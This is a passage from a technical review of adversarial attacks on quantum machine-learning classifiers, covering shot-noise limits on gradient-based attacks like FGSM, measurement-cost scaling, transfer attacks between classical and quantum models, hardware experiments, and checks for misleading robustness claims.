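Shot noise can reverse the sign of a small derivative. If both shifted outputs are near zero and each shifted circuit runs N times, the standard error of the derivative is 1/√(2N). The table shows the effect on a derivative of 0.01.

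| Shots per shifted circuit | Standard error | Wrong sign | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.071 | 44% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 0.022 | 33% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 8% | 84% |
| 50,000 | 0.003 | 0.08% | 99.8% |

The last column follows from the error rate. To first order, a correct sign raises the loss by ε times the size of the derivative, and a wrong sign lowers it by the same amount. If the sign is wrong with probability p, the attacker keeps on average a share 1 − 2p of the increase that a correct sign would give. *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) gives an equivalent formula for normally distributed noise, erf(S/√2), where S is the size of the derivative divided by its standard error.

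The error rates in the table also assume normal noise. A lemma in *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant* (2018) covers any symmetric noise with a single peak. For such noise, the error rate is at most 37% at 1,000 shots and 2.2% at 50,000.

Halving a derivative quadruples the shots needed for the same error rate. Large derivatives need few shots. In the earlier one-qubit example, the shifted outputs were −0.96 and +0.96, so a single shot of each circuit gives the right sign about 96% of the time.

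Small derivatives also contribute less to the attack. Suppose one derivative is 0.1 and another is 0.01. With 1,000 shots per circuit, the attacker almost always gets the right sign for the larger one but gets the wrong sign for the smaller one a third of the time. The attack still keeps 94% of the combined gain.

### Why the cost grows with the number of inputs

On an ordinary computer, finding a gradient with a backward pass often takes no more computation than about five evaluations of the function, as Kakade and Lee (2018) note in *Provably Correct Automatic Subdifferentiation for Qualified Programs*. Finite differences reuse no intermediate results, so they need n + 1 evaluations for n inputs, as *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026) explains.

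Li and colleagues timed ordinary convolutional networks with 16 to 784 inputs. A gradient took about 5.2 times as long as a forward pass, and this ratio showed no upward trend as the number of inputs grew.

A quantum device can't run a backward pass. The parameter-shift rule instead estimates the gradient from two circuits for each encoding angle. With 256 features and 50,000 shots per circuit, one gradient takes 25.6 million shots, or about 43 minutes at 100 microseconds per shot. Classifying the image with 1,024 shots takes about a tenth of a second.

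*Verifying Adversarial Robustness in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) therefore describes FGSM as impractical for high-dimensional data and recommends Mask-FGSM, which Zhang and colleagues used on their 20-qubit classifiers. They measured the full gradient for 20 test images, found the 15% of pixels with the largest average derivatives, and attacked only those pixels in later images. These pixels accounted for at least 90% of the summed absolute derivatives, so a sign step restricted to them keeps about 90% of the first-order gain.

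For 200 images of 225 pixels each, the mask reduces the number of pixel derivatives from 45,000 to about 11,300, including those for the initial 20 images. If the mask always covers 15% of the pixels, the number of derivatives still grows in proportion to the number of pixels.

### The scaling law of Li and colleagues

Li and colleagues ask how many shots a one-step attack needs as the number of input features, d, grows. They call their attack FGSM, but it is not the sign step. It moves the input along the estimated gradient ĝ, scaled to a Euclidean length of ε:

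δ = ε ĝ/‖ĝ‖

Unlike the sign step, it preserves the relative sizes of the derivatives. The derivation makes three assumptions:

1. The loss is linear within a distance ε of the input.
2. The errors in the estimated derivatives are independent and normally distributed. Each has variance σ²/s, where s is the number of shots per feature and σ² is the variance for one shot.
3. The noise is small compared with the true gradient g.

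The scaling law then follows in four steps:

1. On a linear loss, the attack raises the loss by ε‖g‖cos α, where α is the angle between the estimated and true gradients.
2. Noise in the d − 1 directions perpendicular to the true gradient tilts the estimate. On average, cos α ≈ 1 − (d − 1)σ²/(2s‖g‖²).
3. Compared with an exact gradient, the attacker therefore loses about ε(d − 1)σ²/(2s‖g‖) of the rise in the loss.
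4. Keeping this shortfall at a fixed value Δ takes s ≈ εdσ²/(2Δ‖g‖) shots per feature, or R = ds ≈ εd²σ²/(2Δ‖g‖) shots in total.

If ε and ‖g‖ stay fixed, the total grows as d². One factor of d comes from having more derivatives to measure, and the other from having more directions in which noise can tilt the gradient. If ε instead grows as √d, as it does when each feature may change by a fixed amount, the total grows as d^(5/2). Doubling the number of features then multiplies the total by 5.7 rather than 4.

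The extra √d comes from requiring the attack to fall short of the exact attack's gain by no more than a fixed amount Δ. When ε grows as √d, so does that gain, and Δ becomes a smaller share of it as d increases. An attacker who wants a fixed share of the gain, such as 90%, needs a total number of measurements that grows only as d².

Li and colleagues state the third assumption too weakly. They require the error in one derivative to be small compared with the length of the gradient, but step 2 requires this of the combined error in all the derivatives. For 256 derivatives, each equal to 0.01, and 1,000 shots per shifted circuit, the error in each derivative is 0.022 and the gradient's length is 0.16. Their condition seems to hold, but the formula gives an impossible cosine of −1.5.

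### What carries over to the sign step

The d² growth carries over when the attacker wants a fixed share of the gain. If the derivatives themselves follow a normal distribution around zero, both kinds of step keep the same average share when d is large:

1/√(1 + dσ²/(s‖g‖²))

For a constant gradient length, keeping this share fixed takes shots per feature in proportion to d. This comparison isn't in the paper.

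The shortfall can differ for other gradients. With 256 derivatives of 0.01 each, the Euclidean step keeps 41% of its gain at 1,000 shots per circuit, and the sign step keeps 35%. At 50,000 shots, the Euclidean step keeps 95% and the sign step keeps 99.8%. The sign step does better at 50,000 shots because small errors change the direction of the Euclidean step but rarely reverse a sign.

### Simulations with up to 784 inputs

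Li and colleagues tested the law on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images of 16 to 784 pixels, using circuits with 4 to 10 qubits and 200 trainable layers. The encoding stored each pixel's value as the phase of its own amplitude. The budget was ε = √d/32, and each setting used about 200 test images.

The total number of shots grew as d^3.00 on MNIST (95% CI 2.91 to 3.08 for the exponent) and as d^3.07 on Fashion-MNIST. This is faster than d^(5/2) because the gradients became shorter as images grew, with ‖g‖ falling as d^(−0.73) and d^(−0.65). After removing this effect, Li and colleagues found that the shots per pixel grew as d^1.46 and d^1.42, close to the predicted d^1.5. Encoding the data a second time halfway through the circuit barely changed the exponent but doubled the number of circuits.

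For a 784-pixel image, an attack needed 700,000 shots per pixel, or about 500 million in total, to come within about 15% of the exact attack's effect on accuracy. At 100 microseconds per shot, one image would take 15 hours.

Li and colleagues attribute the shrinking gradients to barren plateaus, regions where a deep circuit's output hardly changes with its parameters. But the encoding also makes the gradients shrink. Each pixel changes the phase of a single amplitude of size 1/√(2^q) for q qubits, so the gradient of any ⟨Z⟩ output has length at most 2/√(2^q), roughly 2/√d here. No choice of trainable layers can keep the gradient's length constant, so this encoding cannot achieve the d^(5/2) growth that Li and colleagues predict for circuits without barren plateaus.

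The same bound affects their comparison with classical networks. They report that computing a gradient for a 784-pixel MNIST image takes the equivalent of 50,000 forward passes, compared with about 4 for a classical network. Their calculation lets the attack fall short by one unit of loss. The bound implies that no perturbation within their budget can raise the loss by more than about 0.11, so even an attacker who ignored the gradient would meet this target. The choice of target doesn't affect the exponent, but it makes 50,000 a poor estimate of the number of forward passes needed for a useful attack. Using the 500 million shots instead, with the same 100 shots per forward pass, gives the equivalent of about 5 million forward passes.

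Li and colleagues also tested the Carlini–Wagner attack, an iterative method that balances misclassification against the size of the perturbation. With five steps, the best number of shots per feature and step rose from about 600 at 25 features to 40,000 at 121. They tested four image sizes, too few to estimate an exponent for this growth. A little noise in the gradient sometimes helped the attack, lowering accuracy by up to 0.9 percentage points more than exact gradients did. They suggest that the noise moves the attack out of poor local solutions.

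### The test on an IBM processor

The hardware test used a 4-qubit classifier of 12-pixel digit images. Li and colleagues ran 20 copies of it side by side on a 156-qubit IBM processor and attacked 100 images that the classifier labelled correctly. They ran each shifted circuit 8,192 times and resampled the results to imitate smaller shot counts. They evaluated the attacked images in an exact simulation, so device noise affected only the gradient.

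| Shots per feature | Accuracy under attack, simulated gradient | Accuracy under attack, IBM gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46.3% | 42.2% |
| 2,048 | 12.4% | 14.0% |
| Exact gradient | 10.0% | not available |

With all 8,192 shots per circuit, the measured gradients had a median cosine similarity of 0.98 and a mean of 0.90 with the exact gradients. Device errors therefore left most gradients nearly intact but badly distorted a few, and more shots can't remove that distortion.

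The low-shot result shows that shot noise gives a small classifier little protection. Two shots per feature means running each shifted circuit once, for 24 runs in total, yet the attack fooled the classifier on more than half of the images. The test counted an attack as successful if any point along the step, up to a length of 1.0, changed the label. It had no baseline with random directions, so it can't show how much of this success came from the gradient. Li and colleagues describe the directions measured with so few shots as nearly random.

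Each image had 12 features, so at 2,048 shots per feature, a gradient takes about 25,000 shots, or 2.5 seconds at the speed assumed above. The experiment confirms that shot noise weakens the attack, but it can't test how the number of shots needed grows with d, because d was always 12.

### Measuring many derivatives at once

Li and colleagues argue that no unbiased method can lower the exponent for highly expressive circuits, because an attacker can't measure several derivatives together. They rely on a theorem by Chinzei, Yamano and colleagues (2024), in *Trade-off between Gradient Measurement Efficiency and Expressivity in Deep Quantum Neural Networks*. For n qubits, it states that

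X ≤ 4ⁿ/F − F

F is the average number of derivatives that a device can measure at once, and X measures the range of operations the circuit can perform. A circuit with the maximum X, 4ⁿ − 1, must have F = 1.

The theorem concerns adjustable rotations throughout a circuit, in the limit of infinite depth. The main simulations of Li and colleagues take in all the data in a single layer of commuting gates, meaning gates whose order doesn't matter. Li, Dulal and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Quantum Gradient and Higher-order Derivative Estimation via Generalized Hadamard Test*, describe a way of swapping the roles of gates and measurements. Applied to these classifiers, it gives a much cheaper procedure:

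1. Prepare the encoded state and run the trained layers.
2. Rotate the readout qubit by π/2 about the Z axis.
3. Run the trained layers backwards, measure every qubit, and record how often each bit string occurs.
4. Repeat with a rotation of −π/2, and subtract the second set of frequencies from the first.

The difference for each bit string is an unbiased estimate of the derivative of ⟨Z⟩ with respect to the corresponding pixel. Two circuits therefore give all 784 derivatives of one output, with no extra qubits.

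With R shots in total, the squared errors of all the derivatives add up to at most 4/R for this procedure, and to about d²/R for the parameter-shift rule when the shifted outputs are near zero. At 784 pixels, the parameter-shift rule therefore needs about 150,000 times as many shots for the same accuracy. This calculation, which isn't in either paper, shows that the d³ scaling comes from measuring one derivative at a time and isn't a general limit for these classifiers.

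The procedure has to run for each output and makes the circuit about twice as deep, which increases device noise. It also saves less when the data enter in many layers, because each layer needs its own circuits. Other circuits can be designed so that their gradients take few resources to measure. *Backpropagation scaling in parameterised quantum circuits* (2023) describes structured circuits that reduced the resources needed for training about a hundredfold in a 16-qubit classification test.

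### Why SPSA leaves the exponent open

Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) shifts every feature at once. The attacker chooses a random sign Δᵢ for each feature and a step size c, then estimates every derivative from the same two outputs:

ĝᵢ = Δᵢ[f(x + cΔ) − f(x − cΔ)]/(2c)

Estimating the gradient with a random perturbation pattern Δ takes two circuit evaluations however many parameters there are, as *Hybrid Quantum Neural Networks* (2026) notes. But one pair of outputs shows the attacker only whether Δ raises or lowers the output, so the resulting sign step is either Δ or its opposite. For 256 derivatives of equal size, this step achieves on average only about 5% of the exact FGSM gain, even without shot noise. Averaging over many patterns improves the estimate but takes more circuit evaluations.

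In *Breaking the Shot-Noise Barrier*, Nguyen, Mukherjee and Phan (2026) compare the two methods for training and conclude that SPSA's extra variance cancels its saving per step, so both need the same order of samples. However, a one-step attack can't average the noise over many steps as training can.

The choice of c involves a further trade-off. Reducing c shrinks the difference between the two outputs relative to the shot noise, but a large c biases the gradient estimate because the output curves between the two points.

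Whether this approach can lower the exponent of d in the number of shots needed depends on how c must change with d. Suppose the attacker uses d sign patterns chosen so that the contributions of other features cancel. With R total shots, each estimated derivative has a variance of about 1/(c²R), compared with d/R for the parameter-shift rule. If c can stay constant as d grows, the exponent falls by one. If c has to shrink as 1/√d to keep the bias small, the exponent doesn't change.

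Li and colleagues assume that the loss is linear throughout a region whose radius grows as √d, which would allow a constant c. An attacker could then shift every feature by 1/32 without bias, and the sign patterns would beat the parameter-shift rule above 1,024 features. This estimate isn't in their paper, and the loss of a real circuit may curve too much for this to work. Li and colleagues leave open whether a biased method can lower the exponent for expressive circuits that are hard to simulate.

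### When the attacker can avoid the cost

Li and colleagues state that the effort of measuring the gradient protects a classifier only if an attacker can't simulate its circuit, and all the circuits in their study can be simulated. Transfer attacks and gradient-free searches also avoid measuring the gradient, but the paper leaves both to future work. An attacker building a universal perturbation would still need gradients, but the effort of measuring them would be shared across every input the perturbation fools.

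The encoding in their simulations never becomes hard to simulate relative to the size of the data, because it stores d features in about log₂(d) qubits. The quantum state therefore has about as many amplitudes as the image has pixels, so an attacker who can store the image can also store the state. The work of simulating each layer grows only slightly faster than the number of pixels, and amplitude encoding has the same weakness.

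A classifier that is hard to simulate would need many qubits, so it would encode fewer features in each. Suppose it encodes 60 features in 60 qubits and its derivatives are about 0.01. Measuring their signs with 50,000 shots per shifted circuit takes 6 million shots, or about ten minutes at 100 microseconds per shot. This is much slower than classifying an input, but an attacker could easily do it.

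The attack would need far more measurements if the derivatives shrank exponentially with the number of qubits. Chinzei and colleagues point out that the parameter derivatives of the most expressive deep circuits do shrink this way, which makes those circuits impossible to train efficiently. The circuits whose derivatives cannot be measured together, according to their theorem, are therefore also unlikely to make working classifiers.

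## Transferring attacks to other models and to quantum processors

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes gradients on another model and hopes that the resulting perturbation also works on the target. This avoids measuring gradients on a quantum device. The other model can be a classical neural network trained for the same task or a simulation of the target circuit. Attacks can also transfer from a quantum classifier to a classical network.

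### How to test a transfer

All three kinds of test follow the same steps:

1. Choose inputs that both the source and the target label correctly.
2. Compute the perturbation from the source's gradient, and check that it fools the source.
3. Give the perturbed input to the target without further changes.
4. Count the target's wrong labels as a share of the inputs chosen in step 1.

Without the first step, the target's ordinary mistakes would count as successful attacks. Random signs of the same size again serve as a baseline.

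When one model is classical and the other quantum, the tester has to express the perturbation in shared units, because a step of 0.03 per amplitude can change an image far more than a step of 0.03 per pixel.

To test whether an attack transfers from a simulator to a device, the tester uses the same circuit with the same trained parameters on both. The tester runs the original and perturbed inputs on the device in one batch, so that the same calibration applies to both. The attack succeeds only if the device labels the original correctly and the perturbed input incorrectly.

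To first order, transfer depends on how well the signs of the source and target gradients agree. If they agree on components that make up a share a of the target's summed absolute derivatives, the source's sign step achieves 2a − 1 of the gain of a white-box FGSM step. That is half the gain when a is 75% and none when a is 50%.

### From classical networks to quantum classifiers

Lu and colleagues trained two classical networks on handwritten digits, attacked the networks, and gave the altered images to their quantum classifier. They used FGSM, BIM and the momentum iterative method, in which each step keeps part of the previous step's direction.

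| Source network | Attack | Source accuracy after | Quantum accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | FGSM, one step of 0.3 | 0.6% | 51.6% |
| Convolutional | BIM, 50 steps of 0.01 | 0.07% | 66.4% |
| Convolutional | Momentum, 10 steps of 0.06 | 0.7% | 62.3% |
| Feedforward | FGSM, one step of 0.3 | 1.0% | 56.8% |
| Feedforward | BIM, 50 steps of 0.01 | 0.6% | 68.1% |
| Feedforward | Momentum, 10 steps of 0.06 | 0.8% | 59.9% |

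The quantum classifier was 92.0% accurate before the attack, matching the paper's four-digit classifier. The FGSM images made for the convolutional network lowered the quantum classifier's accuracy by 40.4 percentage points, so they fooled it on at least 44% of the images it had labelled correctly.

This shows that classical attacks can damage a quantum classifier, but the perturbation is large. Changing each pixel by 0.3 gives a perturbation vector 0.6 times as long as the example image vector. The comparison does not include a test with random noise of the same size, so some of the damage may have nothing to do with the gradient.

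In *Benchmarking Adversarially Robust Quantum Machine Learning at Scale*, West, Erfani and colleagues (2022) found much less transfer in this direction. They simulated amplitude-encoding classifiers with 10 or 12 qubits and 200 or more layers. The tasks were to sort digits and clothing into ten classes each, tell ships from lorries, and recognise whether a person in a photograph has black hair. For each task, they attacked 250 test images.

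Images made to fool a small convolutional network also fooled ResNet18, a classical network with a very different design. On the same images, the 200-layer quantum classifier kept reasonable accuracy even when the changes exceeded 0.2 per pixel. The main results use PGD, but FGSM and a third attack, AutoAttack, showed the same pattern.

Wendlinger, Tscharke and Debus (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Adversarial Robustness for Quantum and Classical Machine Learning*, challenge the idea that quantum classifiers resist classical attacks in general. They used the task with four simple symbols described earlier and compared four models:

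- the 8-qubit circuit in which each pixel sets three rotation angles
- a similar circuit with amplitude encoding
- a small convolutional network
- a "Fourier network", a classical network that adds up sines and cosines of weighted inputs, much as the angle-encoding circuit does

They attacked each model on 100 images, using PGD to change each pixel by at most 0.1, and tested the altered images on the other three models. Images made by attacking the Fourier network lowered the angle-encoding circuit's accuracy by about 50 percentage points. The amplitude-encoding circuit kept high accuracy whichever model the attack came from.

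Training also affected the results. For several models, Wendlinger and colleagues calculated a Lipschitz bound, an upper limit on how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. The angle-encoding circuit's bound rose from 73 after 20 passes through the training data to 106 after 100. Penalising large encoding weights during training lowered it to between 12 and 20, below the Fourier network's 25. The penalised circuits also resisted the Fourier network's attacks better. Fraunhofer AISEC, where the three work, concludes in a summary that quantum models were generally no more robust.

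### From quantum classifiers to classical networks

In West and colleagues' simulations, attacks on the 200-layer quantum classifier also fooled both classical networks and a separately trained 500-layer quantum classifier. Attacks transferred less well between the two quantum classifiers than between the two classical networks.

Wu, Adermann and colleagues (2023), in *Radio Signal Classification by Adversarially Robust Quantum Machine Learning*, found the same one-sided pattern in classifiers that identify which of three modulation schemes (ways of carrying data on a radio wave) produced a signal. Their quantum classifier stores 256 numbers per signal in 8 qubits and has 30 layers. PGD examples made for it reduced a convolutional network's accuracy from 96.7% to 43.4%, where guessing would give 33%. Examples made for the convolutional network left the quantum classifier's accuracy fairly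 stable, but it was only 81.2% before the attack.

Wu and colleagues measure attack strength as the perturbation's power relative to the signal's, in decibels. This suits amplitude encoding, which depends only on relative size. At −15 dB, the perturbation is 0.18 times as long as the signal vector, which gives a fidelity of about 0.97 if the two are uncorrelated.

At that strength, a statistical test flagged 28.1% of the PGD examples made for the classical network but only 2.4% of those made for the quantum classifier. The test compares the distribution of values in a signal and ignores their order, so it can miss a change in the waveform's shape.

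Wendlinger and colleagues' results don't fit the one-sided pattern. Attacks on their angle-encoding circuit transferred to the Fourier network, but less strongly than in the other direction. Attacks on their amplitude-encoding circuit failed on every other model.

| Study and quantum encoding | Classical to quantum | Quantum to classical |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, amplitude | Partly works | Not reported |
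| West and colleagues, amplitude | Mostly fails | Works |
| Wu and colleagues, amplitude | Mostly fails | Works |
| Wendlinger and colleagues, angle | Works | Works, less strongly |
| Wendlinger and colleagues, amplitude | Fails | Fails |

### Different features or the wrong source model

West and colleagues attribute the one-sided transfer to the features each model learns. Attacks on their classical networks produced fine patterns that mean nothing to a person, while attacks on the quantum classifiers made recognisable changes, such as filling the gap between trouser legs or adding sleeves to a T-shirt. They infer that the quantum classifiers rely on more meaningful features, so attacks on them also affect classical networks, but the fine patterns don't affect quantum classifiers.

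The explanation fits their images, but it doesn't hold for all quantum classifiers, or even for all those that use amplitude encoding. In Wendlinger and colleagues' experiment, the attack on the amplitude-encoding circuit was the one that scattered changes across the whole image. The circuits differed in depth and the tasks differed in difficulty, so either difference could explain the discrepancy.

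Another possibility is that the attacks fit the source model too closely. If so, attacks from a source that resembles the target should transfer better, and they do. The Fourier network computes the same kind of function as the angle-encoding circuit, and its attacks succeed. A 200-layer quantum classifier is also a useful source for attacking a 500-layer one.

Attacks that are fitted less closely to the source model should also transfer better. In Lu and colleagues' table, all three attacks reduce the source model's accuracy to 1% or less, but single-step FGSM lowers the quantum classifier's accuracy the most. This comparison is only suggestive, because FGSM changes each pixel by the full 0.3, while the steps of an iterated attack can partly cancel, leaving a smaller change.

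Transfer can be one-sided even if neither explanation applies. Suppose a classical network has the gradient (0.7, −0.1, −0.1, 0.1) and a quantum classifier has (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). A sign step made for the quantum classifier raises the classical loss by 0.6ε, or 60% of the maximum. A sign step made for the classical network leaves the quantum loss unchanged, because its four contributions cancel. The two gradients have the same sign only in their first and last components, but the first is the classical network's one large derivative, so the classical loss still rises.

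Differences in how steeply the models' outputs change with their inputs can add to the asymmetry. With amplitude encoding, a perturbation that is uncorrelated with the image and a tenth of its length can change ⟨Z⟩ by at most 0.2. Classical networks have no such limit, so a perturbation that is poorly aligned with their gradients may still change their outputs considerably. None of these studies measures how well the two models' gradients agree, which would help to separate these causes.

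On the present evidence, a poor match between the source model and the target explains more of the results than a special quantum ability to learn robust features. The two explanations are compatible, since models may match poorly because they learn different features. West and colleagues suggest that their quantum classifiers learned "classically intractable features", but they found the attacks on those features by simulating the circuits on ordinary computers. White-box attacks rapidly reduced the accuracy of their 200-layer classifier.

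They also propose detecting attacks by raising an alarm whenever a classical and a quantum classifier disagree. In a test on clothing images, this method flagged 736 of 1,000 attacked images and 227 of 1,000 clean ones. If only 1% of inputs were attacks, about 97% of the alarms would be false. An attacker could also avoid the alarm by generating adversarial examples from the quantum classifier, since these may lead both models to the same wrong label.

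### Approximate state preparation

Preparing the quantum state approximately can weaken a transferred attack. The method in *Efficient State Preparation for Quantum Machine Learning* builds a short circuit that prepares the state to a chosen minimum fidelity, here 60%. On PGD images made for a convolutional network, quantum classifiers trained and tested on these approximate states were more accurate than classifiers that used exact states. The proposed explanation is that the approximation removes part of the perturbation.

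Wu and colleagues used a different approximation for radio signals, which cut the encoding gates from 973 to 155 at a fidelity of about 0.90 and lowered the accuracy on clean signals from 81.2% to 77.5%. The classifier still resisted attacks made for the classical network.

Both results concern attackers who ignore the approximation. *Efficient State Preparation for Quantum Machine Learning* acknowledges that the method isn't random, so an attacker could in principle compute perturbations that account for the approximation. It is not yet known whether the protection would work against such an attacker, or against one with a quantum computer.

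The IBM test of approximate preparation described earlier also offers only weak support. The classifier's accuracy fell from 95% on clean images to 66.8% on perturbed ones. Guessing would give 50%, so the perturbations removed 28 percentage points of the classifier's 45-point advantage over guessing.

### From a simulator to a quantum processor

In *Experimental quantum adversarial learning with programmable superconducting qubits*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2022) gave the first experimental demonstration of adversarial attacks on a quantum classifier. They used 10 qubits of a 36-qubit processor, with average fidelities above 99.94% for one-qubit gates and 99.4% for two-qubit gates. The classifier distinguished 16×16 medical images of hands from those of breasts. It encoded the pixels as rotation angles spread through the circuit, alongside 260 trainable parameters.

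The classifier was trained with gradients measured on the device, but the attacks were computed on an ordinary computer, using iterated gradient ascent with the Adam optimiser rather than a single FGSM step. The device labelled 97% of the 100 test images correctly before the attack and mislabelled all 100 afterwards, including the three or so it had already got wrong.

This is strong evidence that a perturbation computed on an ordinary computer can still work despite the errors of a real device. Ren and colleagues note that the transfer requires a high-quality processor. They repeated the demonstration with handwritten 0s and 1s.

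For quantum data, the attack was optimised on the device itself. The classifier distinguished thermal from localised states of a ten-qubit system. The attacker rotated each qubit by three angles of at most 0.5 radians before the system evolved into the state to be classified. In a sample of 20 correctly classified states, the attack fooled the classifier on all 10 localised states and 5 of the 10 thermal ones.

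Ren and colleagues also retrained the image classifier with adversarial examples, and its accuracy on such examples approached 100%. But the examples came from attacks on the original classifier, and the retrained one started from new random parameters. The result therefore shows that the retrained classifier resists transferred attacks of the kind it was trained on, but not that it would resist a new attack aimed directly at it.

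Zhang and colleagues avoided transfer altogether by measuring the gradients on the processor they attacked. Their 20-qubit classifiers reached 96% test accuracy on handwritten letters and 100% on quantum states. They then compared the attack with a theoretical minimum. If the classifier gives the correct class probability p₁ and the other p₂, no attack can succeed unless it lowers the fidelity by at least

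½(√p₁ − √p₂)²

For p₁ = 0.9, the minimum loss of fidelity is 0.2. *Verifying Adversarial Robustness in Quantum Machine Learning* points out that this minimum can be calculated from the measured outcome probabilities alone. Across ten inputs per task, the measured loss of fidelity when the label changed was on average only about 0.003 above the minimum. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their attack is nearly optimal.

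The measurement doesn't establish that, because it covers only the output qubit. If the off-diagonal entries of that qubit's density matrix are close to zero, any change that makes its two outcomes equally likely matches the minimum, however much the attack has disturbed the other 19 qubits. The attack could therefore agree closely with the minimum at the output and still change the input more than necessary.

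Ajmal and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether FGSM examples transfer from simulator to device. They chose 50 records of attack traffic that their wide-margin classifier labelled correctly in simulation, computed FGSM examples from them in the simulator, and ran the original and altered records on the IBM Fez processor with 1,024 shots per circuit.

| Budget ε | Success in simulation | Success on IBM Fez | 95% interval on the device |
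|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 30% | 28% | 17% to 42% |
| 0.50 | 70% | 74% | 60% to 84% |

The device labelled all 50 originals correctly. The attack had one fewer success on the device than in simulation at the smaller budget and two more at the larger. Fifty records are too few to rule out a moderate loss, since the first interval includes a fall from 30% to 17%. The totals also don't show whether the same records changed labels in simulation and on the device.

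Transfer was likely to work for this circuit. Translating the circuit into the processor's gates increased the number of two-qubit gates from 12 to between 27 and 42. With an error rate of about 0.001 per gate, at least one of 42 gates fails in about 4% of runs. Errors this rare would hardly change an output with a typical margin of 0.54.

Checking the original input once may not be enough, as the narrow-margin classifier shows. Ajmal and colleagues also attacked this classifier on the device, and they attribute the apparent successes at the smallest budget to device error because the perturbation was negligible. For an input with ⟨Z⟩ = 0.03, shot noise alone gives the wrong label in about 17% of 1,024-shot runs, so an original can pass the check and then be misclassified when run again unchanged. Running each original a second time would measure how often this happens.

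In their IBM test, Li and colleagues went in the opposite direction, using gradients measured on a device to attack images that they then evaluated in an exact simulation.

### When the device's noise changes

Perturbations tuned to one noise profile can become less effective when the device changes. According to Ajmal and colleagues, Reers and Maußner call this a deployment shift.

Uneven noise can cause this by reversing the sign of a derivative, just as it can reverse the sign of an output. In the earlier example, noise shrank two terms, +0.40 and −0.35, by 20% and 5%, which changed their sum from +0.05 to about −0.01. If that sum is a derivative, a tuned attack lowers the feature. If a recalibration then swaps the two percentages, the derivative becomes +0.10, and lowering the feature works against the attack.

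An attacker who ignores the noise would raise the feature in both cases. This is the wrong direction under the first profile, but the mistake has little effect because the derivative there is much smaller than under the second, where raising the feature is correct. An untuned attack can therefore be slightly worse than a tuned one on a known device and still work better when the device changes. Averaging the gradient over several plausible noise profiles might serve the same purpose.

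Ajmal and colleagues argue that the deployment shift doesn't arise for their attacks because they computed the attacks without noise. This is reasonable, but they ran the FGSM comparison for the wide-margin classifier in one batch on one processor. To test the argument, they would have to run the same perturbed inputs on several days and several devices, alongside attacks tuned to the first day's noise.

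### From small circuits to deep ones

The hardware results can't be extended directly to circuits like those of West and colleagues. Their 200-layer digit classifier has 39 gates per layer, or 7,800 in total, and loading the image takes a few thousand more. On 10 qubits, 39 gates per layer would be consistent with three rotations per qubit and nine two-qubit gates, or 1,800 two-qubit gates across all layers. At an error rate of 0.001 per two-qubit gate, all 1,800 would work in only about 17% of runs, before counting errors in loading the image.

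If every such error made the output random, the margin would shrink to about a sixth, and the device would need about 36 times as many shots to read the label as reliably. The labels could stay the same, but uneven noise can change them. In West and colleagues' noisy simulations, depolarising noise left the accuracy of the 200-layer classifier unchanged, while amplitude damping severely reduced it. When a device mislabels many originals, few inputs remain for a transfer test, and those may be unusually far from the decision boundary.

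Ren and colleagues' experiment is better evidence about deeper circuits than the IBM Fez test because it used 10 qubits and circuits up to 60 layers deep on a processor with higher two-qubit error rates. But an ordinary computer can easily simulate 10 qubits.

Error correction could make deep circuits behave much more like their noiseless simulations, which would help an attacker who can run the simulation. If the circuit is too large to simulate, the attacker would have to measure gradients on a device or use a classical network or a smaller quantum circuit as the source model. Experiments with 4 or 10 qubits can't show how well those alternatives would work.

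## Checking whether a low success rate means robustness

When FGSM or a transferred attack fails, the classifier may be robust, or it may have errors that the attack is too weak to find. The usual causes of a misleadingly low success rate have recognisable signs.

| Possible problem | Warning sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Too few steps, or steps too short | An iterated attack does less damage than FGSM | Use at least 100 steps, long enough to reach the edge of the budget |
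| Missing or misleading gradients | Gradient-free or transferred attacks beat the white-box attack | Compare some derivatives with finite differences, and add attacks of both those kinds |
| Random outputs | The same input gets different labels in repeated runs | Average each gradient over several runs, and attack a copy with the randomness fixed |
| A classical component does the work | Robustness survives when something trivial replaces the circuit's output | Retrain the model with a classical replacement for the circuit |
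| One lucky training run | The results come from a single trained model | Train from several random starts |
| Budget too small for the encoding | The margin alone rules out success | Calculate the smallest budget that could change a label, and test above it |

The second problem, usually called gradient masking, occurs when adversarial examples exist near the input but the computed gradient doesn't lead to them. In a quantum classifier, software that returns a label instead of a probability can cause this, because a label's derivative is zero almost everywhere. Using the wrong shift in the parameter-shift rule can also cause gradient masking.

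Raising the perturbation budget ε until a working attack must succeed tests the whole set-up at once. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, an attacker with ε = 0.5 can turn every image the same uniform grey. No classifier can then beat guessing, so accuracy well above chance means the attack is failing to find perturbations that exist.

The budget check requires only the margin and the encoding. The earlier example image has 256 pixels and a length of 8. If amplitude encoding gives it an output of ⟨Z⟩ = 0.56, changing the label requires a trace distance of at least 0.28. A change of ε per pixel can produce a trace distance of at most 2ε, so no attack with ε below 0.14 can succeed on this image. A success rate of zero at ε = 0.10 would therefore reflect real robustness to changes of that size, but slightly larger changes might still succeed.

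### What the QShield circuit computes

Several of these problems occurred together in one hybrid model, which Azimi, Prakash and colleagues (2026) presented in *QShield* in April as a quantum defence for image classifiers. In a December revision, they audited the same model, renamed QShield-Net, and traced its apparent robustness largely to other causes.

QShield-Net attaches a simulated circuit of four qubits to ResNet18. It processes an image as follows:

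1. The software adds weak random noise to the pixels, and ResNet18 computes a score for each class.
2. The software standardises the scores, so that they always form a vector of the same length, and rotates this vector in a random direction. It draws a new rotation every time the model runs.
3. The rotated numbers set the angles of R_X, R_Y and R_Z gates on each qubit. CNOT gates then entangle the qubits, and the simulation adds weak device noise.
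4. Each measured bit string stands for a class, so the circuit produces its own set of class probabilities.
5. A small neural network chooses a weight α for each image and uses it to mix the circuit's probabilities with ResNet18's.

Azimi and colleagues prove that the circuit's measurement statistics are classical. After the rotations, qubit i gives 0 with probability (1 + cos θₓ cos θᵧ)/2, where θₓ and θᵧ are its R_X and R_Y angles. The CNOT gates then only rearrange bit strings, and the qubits are measured immediately afterwards. Tossing four independent biased coins and relabelling the results would therefore reproduce the statistics, however entangled the state is. Device noise only adds random bit flips. The formula matched the full simulation to within 4 × 10⁻⁷.

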